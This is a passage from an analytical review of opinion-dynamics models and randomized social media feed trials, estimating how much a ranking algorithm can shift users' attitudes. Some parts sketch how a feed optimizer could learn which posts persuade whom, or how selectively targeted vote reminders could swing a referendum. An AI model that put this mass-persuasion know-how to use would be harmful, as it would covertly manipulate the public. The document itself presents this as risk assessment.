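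Eight of the 80 people ended up outside the range of their group's initial answers, which can't happen if people only average opinions. In an earlier example, a feed that only redistributed existing views couldn't push anyone past the most favourable starting opinion. This experiment suggests that such a limit holds for most people but not everyone, even on a topic as minor as food for a boat trip.

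### Stubbornness changes with the issue

The model treats θ as fixed, but the 2016 experiment suggests that it can change within hours. Friedkin and colleagues measured each student's influence as the share of the group's settled opinions that came from that student's initial opinion, which averages 0.25 in a group of four. Students who had more influence on earlier dilemmas were more stubborn on the next one. An extra 0.1 of influence was associated with about 0.05 more stubbornness after the first dilemma, and an extra 0.1 of average influence was associated with about 0.17 more after 14 dilemmas.

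The researchers attribute this to people becoming more assertive when they get their way and more accommodating when they don't. But part of the pattern could appear even if nobody changed. Some people are always stubborn, and an average over 14 dilemmas identifies them better than a single dilemma does, so the link would still grow stronger. That wouldn't explain why more students refused to be influenced at all as the experiment went on.

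In *How Truth Wins in Opinion Dynamics Along Issue Sequences*, Friedkin and Bullo (2017) turned to problems with a correct answer. Medina (2017), in *The Dynamics of Opinion*, reports Friedkin's account of the group tests, in which people's openness to influence varied with the issue. People who know a topic well are unlikely to be swayed, but someone who seems authoritative can manipulate people who don't know it well, even when the seeming authority is wrong.

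The 2019 paper includes an example of how much the type of question matters. Friedkin and colleagues gave 104 people a budgeting problem with one correct solution, and about a third got it wrong at first. After discussion, 27 of the 30 groups agreed on an answer, and all 27 chose the correct one. If people had averaged right and wrong answers with similar weights, many groups would have settled somewhere in between. The Friedkin-Johnsen model can reproduce this result only if people with the right answer are very stubborn on this problem and the others aren't.

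People can partly settle whether the congestion charge would reduce traffic by showing one another evidence, but they can't settle whether drivers ought to pay for using the roads that way. The same resident could have a low θ on the first question and a high one on the second, so an analyst should be wary of using a value measured on a different issue.

Stubbornness may also depend on how other people react. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* describes an experiment in which pairs of people exchanged opinions on screens and could watch each other's opinions change. People became more confident when they saw their partner's opinion change. A feed that showed Ben people coming to agree with him might therefore make him harder to persuade later, even if it didn't change his opinion.

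### Averaging compared with other rules

A model can fit the data well even if people follow a different rule. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri compared averaging with *Bayesian learning*, in which people work out the evidence behind each guess they see. If Ivo and Jo have both copied Kim, a Bayesian treats their three guesses as one piece of evidence, while someone who averages counts them as three.

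The researchers put people into networks of seven and gave each person a private clue about which of two possibilities was true. Participants then guessed repeatedly, seeing their neighbours' previous guesses each time. The researchers tested 665 people in Indian villages and 350 university students in Mexico. They estimated that about 10% of the villagers were Bayesian, compared with about half of the students. The rest followed the majority of the guesses they saw, which is the yes-or-no version of DeGroot averaging.

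This supports using averaging models for most people, and it implies that a feed could persuade many of them just by repeating the same evidence in different posts. But nobody in the experiment had an opinion beforehand, so it couldn't test whether people are drawn back to their starting opinions.

Few experiments test a model on people whose data the researchers didn't use to fit it. Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016) did so in *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour*. They asked 861 people online to judge quantities in pictures and revise their answers after seeing other people's. The model gave each person a single number for how far they move towards others' answers. Its predictions of the revisions were useful, and they were better when the researchers knew how the person had behaved before. A control experiment suggested that more than two-thirds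 of the remaining error came from people being unpredictable rather than from flaws in the model.

Random changes of mind largely cancel out over a million residents, so an analyst can sometimes predict the shift in average opinion even when nobody can forecast what Ana will think next week. Majorities are harder to predict, because a close vote can depend on people near the midpoint, who may cross it by chance.

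The weights in $W$ probably depend on how confident people seem. In *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, Moussaid, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) showed people another person's answer to a factual question along with that person's confidence. From the results, they built a model in which a group's opinion is drawn toward either one very confident person or a large enough number of less confident people who agree. A feed could therefore gain influence by ranking confident posts higher, without changing the stance of what it shows, since readers would give its posts more weight.

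### Whether disagreement pushes people apart

Averaging models assume that people always move towards the opinions they hear. In some other models, people move away from opinions they strongly disagree with, which could reverse the effect of a feed. *Polarization on Social Media* (2024) uses simulations to show that different assumptions about attraction and repulsion lead to opposite predictions about whether shielding users from unfamiliar opinions raises or lowers polarization.

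*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two experiments that tested for repulsion and found none, either when opinions were far apart or when people disliked the person they disagreed with. People moved further towards an opinion the more it differed from their own, as averaging predicts. This counts against the bounded confidence models in which people ignore distant views.

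Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi (2020), in *Learning Opinion Dynamics from Social Traces*, used political conversations on Reddit to fit a model that allowed for both attraction and repulsion, and also found little sign of repulsion. But there is contrary evidence, including a field experiment on Twitter in which Republicans became more conservative after following an account that shared liberal posts. Averaging is the better default for most issues, but where party loyalty is strong, an analyst should also calculate what happens if some people move away from the views they are shown.

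### Estimating influence in larger networks

In larger networks, researchers have to infer influence from other data. In *Social Influence Network Theory*, Friedkin did this for five separate groups totalling 267 people involved in school board decisions. The issue was whether schools with weak results should get extra money or funding should depend only on the number of students. Friedkin estimated $W$ from who discussed things with whom, who asked whom for advice and who were friends. He then worked backwards from people's current positions to the starting opinions of the most influential members.

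In one group, 61% preferred funding by student numbers, and according to the model, reversing a single administrator's starting opinion would cut this to 6%. But the starting opinions were estimated using the model itself, so the exercise couldn't test whether the model was right. These estimates also ranged from −267 to 45, which suggests that working backwards turns small errors in the data into very large ones.

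Randomized experiments give firmer evidence. *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks* (Aral and Walker, 2012) studied a Facebook app for sharing opinions about films. The app sent automatic messages about its users' activity to randomly chosen friends, and the researchers recorded which friends then adopted the app. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the researchers could attribute any extra adoptions among them to the messages.

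In a sample of 1.3 million users, younger people were more susceptible than older ones, and married people were the least susceptible. Influential people were also less susceptible than others. If influential people were also less susceptible on political opinions, that would offer some protection against a feed. In the star network, concentrating stubbornness in Hana, the hub, lowered the feed's share of the average from 33% to 25%. But trying an app is a much smaller step than changing one's mind about a tax, and people who are hard to interest in an app may be easier to persuade about other things.

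#### Why similar friends look like influential friends

Without randomization, it is very hard to separate influence from similarity. Suppose half the city cycles and half drives, everyone's closest friend travels the same way they do, and nobody influences anybody. Each month, 30% of the undecided cyclists and 5% of the undecided drivers come to support the congestion charge.

| Closest friend in month 1 | Undecided people who become supporters in month 2 |
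|---|---|
| Became a supporter | 25% |
| Stayed undecided | 14% |

In this table, people whose friend is a supporter are nearly twice as likely to become supporters themselves, but only because they are more likely to be cyclists. Someone who sees only the table would mistake this for the friend's influence. Knowing who changed first doesn't prevent the mistake, and neither does comparing only people who started with the same opinion, as the table already does. Comparing cyclists with cyclists would prevent it here, but in a real city, friends resemble each other in many ways that no data set records.

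In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2011) proved that if unrecorded traits affect both who becomes friends and how people behave, data on friendships and behaviour can't in general separate influence from similarity. Ravazzi and colleagues point out that direct influence is also hard to tell from indirect influence. If Ben changes his mind after Ana does, someone else may have influenced them both.

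*Distinguishing Influence-Based Contagion from Homophily-Driven Diffusion in Dynamic Networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) studied how a mobile service spread among 27 million users of an instant messaging network, and concluded that earlier methods would have overestimated influence by 300% to 700%.

Overestimating how much people influence one another can also make a feed look more powerful than it is. Suppose people really give a weight of 0.4 to their starting opinion (their stubbornness), 0.1 to the feed and 0.5 to other people, so the feed share is 20%. An analyst who measures the feed weight correctly but puts the weight on other people at 0.7 has only 0.2 left for stubbornness, and so estimates the feed share at 33%.

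#### Forecasting posts

Some researchers fit opinion models to social media posts and test their predictions. In *Learning and Forecasting Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, De, Valera and colleagues (2016) used tweets about several news events. Each user in their model has an underlying opinion that shifts when the people they follow post. They fitted the model to earlier tweets, and it predicted the sentiment of later ones more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

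A model can forecast opinions accurately and still estimate influence wrongly. If 90% of users post on the same side this month as last month, predicting that nobody changes is 90% accurate but doesn't explain why they stay put. A model can also forecast well by mistaking similarity between friends for influence, since similar people tend to post similar things. Its forecasts would fail when someone changed the feed, because the friends' posts were never the cause. Judging how much a feed could shift opinion requires predicting the effects of such changes.

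### When yes-or-no answers hide stubbornness

Surveys and posts often show only which side someone is on. Suppose a resident starts at 0.2, gives the feed a weight of 0.05, and sees posts with a stance of 0.9 from both the feed and friends. This person settles at 0.83 if their stubbornness is 0.1 and at 0.55 if it is 0.5. In both cases, a yes-or-no poll would show a switch from "no" to "yes" in the first round and no change after that, even though the feed share would be 33% in the first case and 9% in the second.

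Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, found the same problem in a simulated network of ten people. They recorded which side each person was on at ten points in time, then searched for combinations of starting opinions and stubbornness that would produce exactly the same record. More than one combination fitted, even though they allowed each person only two possible starting opinions and four levels of stubbornness.

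Real data are usually worse. Xing and colleagues note that online discussions often contain only a few posts from each person, which researchers sort into categories such as "for", "against" and "neutral". The team could reduce the number of matching combinations by assuming stubbornness lay within a narrow range, but an analyst would need other evidence to justify that range. Asking people how strongly they support the charge, on a scale from 0 to 100, would help much more than repeating the yes-or-no question more often.

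### An experiment that would measure the feed share

Randomly assigning feeds would separate the feed's influence from similarity between friends. Suppose researchers take many pairs of friends like Ana and Ben, with a stubbornness of 0.3 and a feed weight of 0.1. They randomly pick half the pairs to see posts with an average stance of 0.8, and the other pairs see posts with an average stance of 0.4. Everyone regularly reports their opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

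| Round | Difference in average opinion between the two sets of pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.078 |
| Settled | 0.100 |

The feeds differ by 0.4 and the opinions eventually differ by 0.1, so the feed share is 25%. The researchers don't have to know how long a round lasts, because the feed share depends only on where the difference in opinions levels off. If they stop after the first round, they will underestimate the feed share at 10%.

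Researchers should keep asking participants for their opinions after everyone has gone back to the same feed. If the Friedkin-Johnsen model is right, the difference in opinion between the groups will fade about as fast as it appeared. If it lasts, the feed has probably changed people's starting opinions, and a longer campaign could move them much further.

Researchers also need to assign whole groups of friends to the same feed. If Ana saw posts at 0.8 and Ben saw posts at 0.4, the feeds would add only 0.04 to the difference between them, because each friend's opinion would also shift the other's. Comparing individuals this way would give a feed share of 10% instead of 25%. Researchers can't completely separate friendship groups in a large network, so some of this error would remain.

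### How far the laboratory results carry over

Most of the evidence for the Friedkin-Johnsen model comes from groups of two to four people. In the 2016 experiment, a typical discussion lasted 11 minutes and the longest lasted 27. The questions were about hypothetical investments and diets, and participants lost nothing by changing their answers. I wouldn't treat 0.5 to 0.7 as the likely range of stubbornness for residents debating a congestion charge.

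The true value of stubbornness could be higher or lower, because an 11-minute discussion can't capture several effects. Stubbornness may be higher on issues that affect people's daily lives, as the charge does for drivers. But many residents will barely have thought about the charge before they see posts about it, so their starting opinions will be weak. Over months, people may also forget what they first thought, and their starting opinions may change.

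Small groups also can't test the parts of the theory that depend on network structure, such as the advantage of reaching hubs or the danger of isolating easily swayed people. Experiments with 20 to 30 people, such as the naming and voting games described earlier, come closer, but they tested tipping points and vote-switching rather than attachment to starting opinions. None of the chips experiments measured β. Randomized trials on live feeds come closer to doing so because they change what real users see for weeks or months.

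### Why simulated people can't replace real ones

Language models can play social media users, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 users discussing remote work. Recommending posts or new contacts increased polarization, but the effect was smaller in comparisons between runs where users had seen the same number of posts.

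Such a simulation can't measure stubbornness, because the researchers choose it. Each simulated user's instructions included one of five descriptions, ranging from easily persuaded to almost immovable. The users also had no memory of earlier posts or of their own starting opinions, so the simulation leaves out the pull back toward those opinions, which is the feature of the Friedkin-Johnsen model that most limits a feed's influence.

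The simulated users' responses also depended on which language model played them. The table gives average drift on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Language model | Chance of changing opinion, least to most stubborn | Moved further away after a post from the other side | Average drift per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 64% to 33% | 27% | −0.015 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% to 51% | 40% | about 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72% to 37% | 31% | +0.011 |

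The drift is a tendency to move in one direction whatever the mix of posts. If it stayed constant, over ten posts it would move GPT-4.1-mini's users by 0.11 towards remote work and DeepSeek's by about 0.15 away from it. A real feed's effect could easily be smaller. The simulated users also moved away from opposing views in 27% to 40% of cases, whereas Takács and colleagues found no such tendency in people.

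A more capable model might imitate people better, but researchers would have to compare it with people to find out. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues call the match with human behaviour an open question. Even a model that reproduces survey answers accurately might be wrong about how those answers change after people see a different feed for months, which researchers need to know to estimate the system's control over opinion.

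Simulations are more useful for deciding what to test. In one trial, the researchers added a dismissive sentence to a post without changing its stance. Simulated users who disagreed with the post then moved towards it by an average of 0.03, compared with 0.12 without the sentence. If real people react the same way, a feed that promotes angry posts because they draw comments would persuade fewer opponents than its average stance suggests. Researchers could test this with a few hundred volunteers.

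## Reading the field experiments on real feeds

Researchers who assign feeds at random avoid mistaking similarity between friends for influence. Since 2020, they have run several large trials of this kind on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X. Some trials shifted attitudes slightly and others had no measurable effect, probably in part because the researchers changed different things about the feed and asked different questions afterwards.

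### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The other, the default, ranked posts with an algorithm and added some from accounts the user didn't follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run a trial without X's help. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a feed picked at random. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

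About 24% of them had been using the chronological feed, and the researchers switched the algorithm on for some of this group. The other 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, and the researchers switched the algorithm off for some of them. They compared the people who switched with those who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For the attitude measures, a positive number means a more conservative position.

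| Measure | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Objections to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

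Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. None of the effects of switching the algorithm off is statistically significant.

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small. On a bell curve, it would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be a third as large or nearly twice as large. On individual questions, people who switched the algorithm on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

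It makes sense that these views moved and party loyalty didn't. Someone who has voted for the same party for 20 years has a firm starting opinion about it, but may have only a weak one about a recent investigation.

The tilt toward conservative posts was also small. They made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, which still contained nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The share from news organizations changed much more, falling from 26.7% to 11.3%, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The trial can't show which of these changes shifted people's views.

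Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the effect, although the sample is too small to be sure. Democrats' views hardly moved, even though the algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. Bounded confidence models predict this kind of result, because in them people ignore views far from their own. The increase in conservative posts is consistent with the PNAS finding that X promotes posts that go against users' values.

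### Why switching the algorithm off changed so little

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the effect of a feed fades about as fast as it appeared. If seven weeks with the algorithm shift attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, seven weeks without it should undo a similar shift. Chance is unlikely to explain why the trial didn't detect this reversal, because the switch-off half had about three times as many participants, which made its estimates more precise.

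Gauthier and colleagues offer a different explanation: the algorithm changes whom people follow. Among participants who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. The clearest increase was in following conservative activists. People who switched the algorithm off didn't significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

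Suppose the accounts Ana follows post about the congestion charge with an average stance of 0.40. She switches to the algorithmic feed, which shows her an average of 0.50, and follows some of the accounts it recommends. If she then goes back to the chronological feed, it shows her an average of 0.48 because she still follows those accounts. With a feed share of 25%, switching the algorithm on raises her settled opinion by 0.025, but switching it off lowers it by only 0.005. A trial that only switched the algorithm off would underestimate its effect by a factor of five.

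The researchers could check part of this directly because they had recorded what some participants would see on each feed. For people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts on the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched, with a wide 95% interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points. The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the trial.

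But nobody in the trial switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the explanation combines evidence from two different groups of people. A lasting change in starting opinions would produce the same asymmetry. Long-time users of the algorithmic feed might have absorbed the views it showed them so thoroughly that removing it no longer made a difference. This possibility is the more serious risk, because a small bias could then build up over years.

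### How far to trust the X result

Some participants didn't stay on the feed they were paid to use. About 85% said they had used it always or most of the time, and among those who installed a browser extension that recorded their feed, 89% were on the right one. These lapses make the two groups more alike, so they would normally hide an effect rather than create one.

About a fifth of participants dropped out before the final survey. The dropout rate was almost identical for the two assigned feeds, but slightly higher for people who had to switch feeds (22.7%) than for those who didn't (20.9%). Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far these extra dropouts could have distorted the result under extreme assumptions about who had left, and concluded that the dropouts didn't explain the result.

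A bigger problem is that the whole switch-on result comes from the 24% who started on the chronological feed, about 1,200 people who had chosen to avoid the default. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to be white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Reweighting the sample for these differences didn't change the result much, but it can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as a desire to control what one reads.

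This doesn't undermine the estimate for the 1,200, because the switch was randomly assigned among them, but nobody knows what switching the algorithm on would do to the other 76%. People who accept the default might be easier to sway. Many of the 1,200 had probably used the algorithmic feed before rejecting it, so even for them the trial may not have measured the effect of a first encounter.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

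X's algorithm had no effect on how people felt about the other party, but a feed built to change those feelings changed them. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and flagged any post with at least four.

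The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. The first three days only recorded how people normally felt, so the changed feeds ran for just a week. In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group.

People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (95% interval 0.2 to 4.8). Both effects could therefore be close to zero. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), the version published in Science, summarizes the effect as two points in either direction.

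The two effects are about equal, although the first experiment changed the feed much more than the second. Flagged posts normally made up 10.6% of what people saw. The first experiment cut them by 91%, or nearly 10 percentage points of the feed, while the second increased them by 23%, or about 2.4 points. If the effect were proportional to the change in the feed, the first effect would be about four times the second. The results don't rule this out, because an effect of 0.3 degrees per percentage point would give 2.9 and 0.7 degrees, and both are within the intervals.

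While using the feed with fewer flagged posts, people also reported less anger and sadness, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey a day after the trial. Most participants hadn't noticed any change to their experience of X. The reordering had no measurable effect on how much they used X or how often they liked or shared posts.

#### Six months on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer trial with a similar method in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Their browser extension changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They tested five ranking systems against the platforms' own. One promoted compassionate and thoughtful posts and demoted insults, and another added news from a politically balanced set of sources.

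Averaged over the five systems, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. On the broader index of affective polarization that the researchers chose in advance, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant. Only three of the ten main outcomes changed. But the effects of all five systems went in the same direction, which makes a fluke less likely.

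Six months of treatment therefore had no more effect than one week did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts this, since the effect of a constant feed soon reaches its limit. The comparison is rough, because the ranking systems differed and Stray and colleagues' extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Many participants also stopped answering surveys, and only 3,739 completed the last one, although the researchers found no sign that this had skewed the result.

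Time spent on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, but time spent on X rose by about 20 seconds a day. Companies may therefore be able to change their users' attitudes a little with almost no loss of engagement, which is reassuring if they aim to reduce hostility but worrying otherwise.

### The 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known evidence that feeds don't change opinion comes from a series of trials that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran with outside academics during the 2020 US election. In one trial, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved randomly chosen users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023).

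Their feeds changed a lot. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Facebook users also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Participants spent much less time on both platforms, yet the researchers found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Related trials had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a trial that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users, with no measurable effect on eight attitudes. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* reports the same for one that removed most reshared posts for three months, although those users learned less about the news. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on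 people's opinions of the candidates or on whether they voted.

#### The dispute over what Facebook was running

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook hadn't been running its normal algorithm. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with this altered version but didn't report the changes.

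Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. The trial had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If such content made up 10% of the chronological feed, it would have made up 5.9% of the algorithmic one. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic figure by 24% for the whole trial, that figure would have been 7.8% without them, and the algorithmic feed would have had 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

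This correction is only rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the period of low exposure that Bagchi and colleagues identified began on election day, almost halfway through the trial. Their criticism concerns what people saw rather than what they thought, so it gives no direct reason to believe that Facebook's normal algorithm changes attitudes. It does mean that the trial compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm, and it shows how a company could influence a study of its own feed, by accident or on purpose.

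#### Explaining the null result

The X trial suggests another reason why the Meta trials found no effect on attitudes. The Meta trials switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for a long time, and doing this on X didn't change attitudes either. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced which pages and groups people followed, much of its effect would have remained after it was switched off.

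This may be only part of the answer, because switching the algorithm off did change what Facebook users saw. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the posts people care about most stayed in their feeds even though the overall mix changed. Only a trial that switched the algorithm on for new users, or for people who had avoided it, could test this on Facebook.

Gauthier and colleagues also point to studies in which researchers paid people to leave a platform. Those who leave lose contact with the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. Leaving Facebook in 2018 made people less polarized. In 2020, leaving reduced support for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave also have more free time and hear less from their friends, so these studies can't show how much of the effect comes from ranking.

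The results also depend on what the researchers measured. Suppose Democrats average 0.30 on the congestion charge and Republicans average 0.70. If a feed moves both groups up by 0.05, the gap between them is still 0.40, so a measure of polarization would show no change. Researchers found no effect of switching feeds on affective polarization in either the X trial or the Meta trials, but in the X trial some attitudes toward specific policies and recent events did shift.

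### What people pass on to their friends

These trials measured how a feed affected the people who used it. Facebook's voting experiment also measured how much of the effect those people passed on to others. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes how Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message encouraging them to vote on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, along with pictures of friends who had clicked a button saying they had voted. About 600,000 people saw the message without the pictures, and another 600,000 saw no message.

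The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million of these users. The message with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the message without pictures had no effect. A person's chance of voting rose by a further 0.22 points for each close friend who received the message with pictures. Bond and colleagues defined close friends as those who interacted most on Facebook, and the average user had about ten. They estimated that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

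*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. It estimated that the experiment produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends. The indirect effect was therefore twice the direct one, compared with almost five times in 2010.

These ratios are hard to reproduce with an averaging model. Even if people give all their weight to one another's opinions, each round of conversation can add, in total, at most as much as the feed's direct effect. A ratio of almost five would therefore take at least five rounds in a single day, with nobody giving any weight to their own starting opinion. Either turnout spreads in some other way, perhaps because people don't want their friends to see that they haven't voted, or the 2010 estimate is too high. These experiments don't justify multiplying a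 feed's direct effect on opinion by five, or even by two.

These experiments are more useful for showing where influence travels. In 2010, close friends made up 7% of Facebook friendships but accounted for all the detectable spread of voting. If opinions spread in the same way, a model that weights every followed account equally would put most of the weight in $W$ in the wrong place. Much of the influence would also pass between people who talk face to face, where a platform can't rank what they say.

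The 2012 experiment also separated the effect of the message at the top of the page from that of ordinary feed posts reporting that a friend had voted. The message influenced close friends of the people who saw it, but the posts had no detectable effect on close friends of the people who saw them. This may be because the posts competed with everything else in the feed, or because they had no button to click. Most of what a feed optimizer shows people is more like those posts than like the message.

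Getting people to vote is also different from changing their minds. A reminder can get a supporter of the congestion charge to the polls without persuading anyone else to support it. A platform that showed the reminder only to supporters could change the result of a referendum, even though a survey would show no shift in opinion.

### What the trials leave untested

None of these trials tested a feed designed to change people's opinions on an issue. The systems that Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues built come closest, but most of them were meant to change hostility between parties, and the researchers fixed the ranking rules in advance. A feed optimizer built to get the congestion charge passed could regularly survey users, learn which posts persuade which people, and adjust what it shows them. Its effects could therefore be larger than those measured so far, but they could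 also be smaller, since users who noticed the slant might trust the feed less or leave.

The trials were also short. The longest lasted six months, whereas people use these platforms for years. Suppose a feed's posts are 0.40 more favourable to the charge than residents' starting opinions, and the feed share is 5%. Opinions rise by 0.02 and level off. After five years, the shift is still 0.02 if starting opinions never change, but 0.09 if each year's settled opinions become the next year's starting opinions. A six-month trial would show a shift of 0.02 in both cases.

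Later surveys could help distinguish these cases, but Piccardi and colleagues ran their last survey one day after the changed feeds ended, and Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs at the end of the seven weeks.

The feed trials also changed what a few thousand people saw while nearly everyone they knew stayed on the ordinary feed. As with Ana and Ben, comparing individuals therefore probably understates the feed share. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the 2020 Meta trial also couldn't detect effects that arise when ranking changes what people write. Stray and colleagues expect their ranking systems to reduce polarization more if a platform used them for everyone, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write less divisive posts. This is plausible but untested, and opponents of a change could also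 adapt, for example by buying advertisements elsewhere.

The 2010 voting experiment came closest to treating everyone, since 98% of its users received the message with pictures. But it lasted one day and measured turnout rather than opinion. A platform could learn more by changing the feed for everyone in some cities and nobody in others, preferably cities with few friendships between them. Even that experiment would miss part of the effect, because national politicians and journalists write for the whole country and would have little reason to change their posts for a few cities.

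## Combining the evidence into an estimate

The best single measurement of how a real feed changes attitudes is the shift of 0.12 standard deviations that Gauthier and colleagues found after people on X switched the algorithm on for about seven weeks. Turning that number into an estimate for a whole population over a year takes several assumptions, so the result is an illustration and not a forecast:

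- The feed's posts sit one standard deviation from the user's opinion and stay there. The trial recorded how many posts were conservative, not how far their stance was from the reader's.
- The effect is the same for everyone, although it comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed.
- Starting opinions don't change.
- For now, the user talks to nobody and gives any remaining weight to their own current opinion.

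On these assumptions, the trial closed 12% of the gap between the user and the feed. If the effect had already levelled off after seven weeks, it is still 0.12 after a year. If nothing pulls the user back, each further seven weeks closes another 12% of whatever gap remains. A year contains about 7.4 such periods, so the shift reaches

$$1 - 0.88^{7.4} \approx 0.61$$

The estimate lies between 0.12 and 0.61, depending on stubbornness. Every row of this table gives a shift of 0.12 after seven weeks, assuming one round of the model per week.

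| Stubbornness θ | Feed weight β | Shift after 14 weeks | After a year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.044 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The trial measured attitudes only once after the switch, so its results can't distinguish between these rows. A second survey at 14 weeks would help, but it would need a larger sample, because the 95% interval around the 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) is wider than the difference between the top and bottom rows at 14 weeks. Including that interval as well as the differences between rows widens the range after a year to between 0.04 and 0.83.

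The assumed distance between the user and the posts matters less. If the posts are two standard deviations away, the highest one-year figure rises from 0.61 to 0.74 and the lowest stays at 0.12.

The lower rows have somewhat better support, since six months of altered feeds changed people's feelings about the other party no more than one week did. But those trials measured hostility between parties, and opinions about a recent news event may change more easily. New users of X's algorithm also started following different accounts, which could keep changing their opinions after the direct effect of the ranking had levelled off.

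### From one user to everyone

This estimate assumes a user who talks to nobody, but real participants have friends, nearly all of whom stayed on their usual feed. Suppose θ = 0.2 and β = 0.02, and people give the remaining 0.78 to their friends' opinions and none to their own current opinion. If one user gets a new feed and their friends don't, the friends' opinions stay the same and the user moves by 0.02 of the gap, which equals the feed weight β.

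If everyone gets the new feed, the friends move too, and each person's shift adds to everyone else's. The population settles at the feed share, 0.02/0.22, or 0.09 of the gap. The ratio between the two effects is

$$\frac{1}{\theta+\beta} = \frac{1}{0.22} \approx 4.5$$

This multiplier is smaller when people give weight to their own current opinion, because less of the feed's effect depends on friends. If they split the 0.78 equally between themselves and their friends, one treated user moves by 0.033 and the multiplier falls to 2.8. The multiplier is 1 for someone who listens to no other users.

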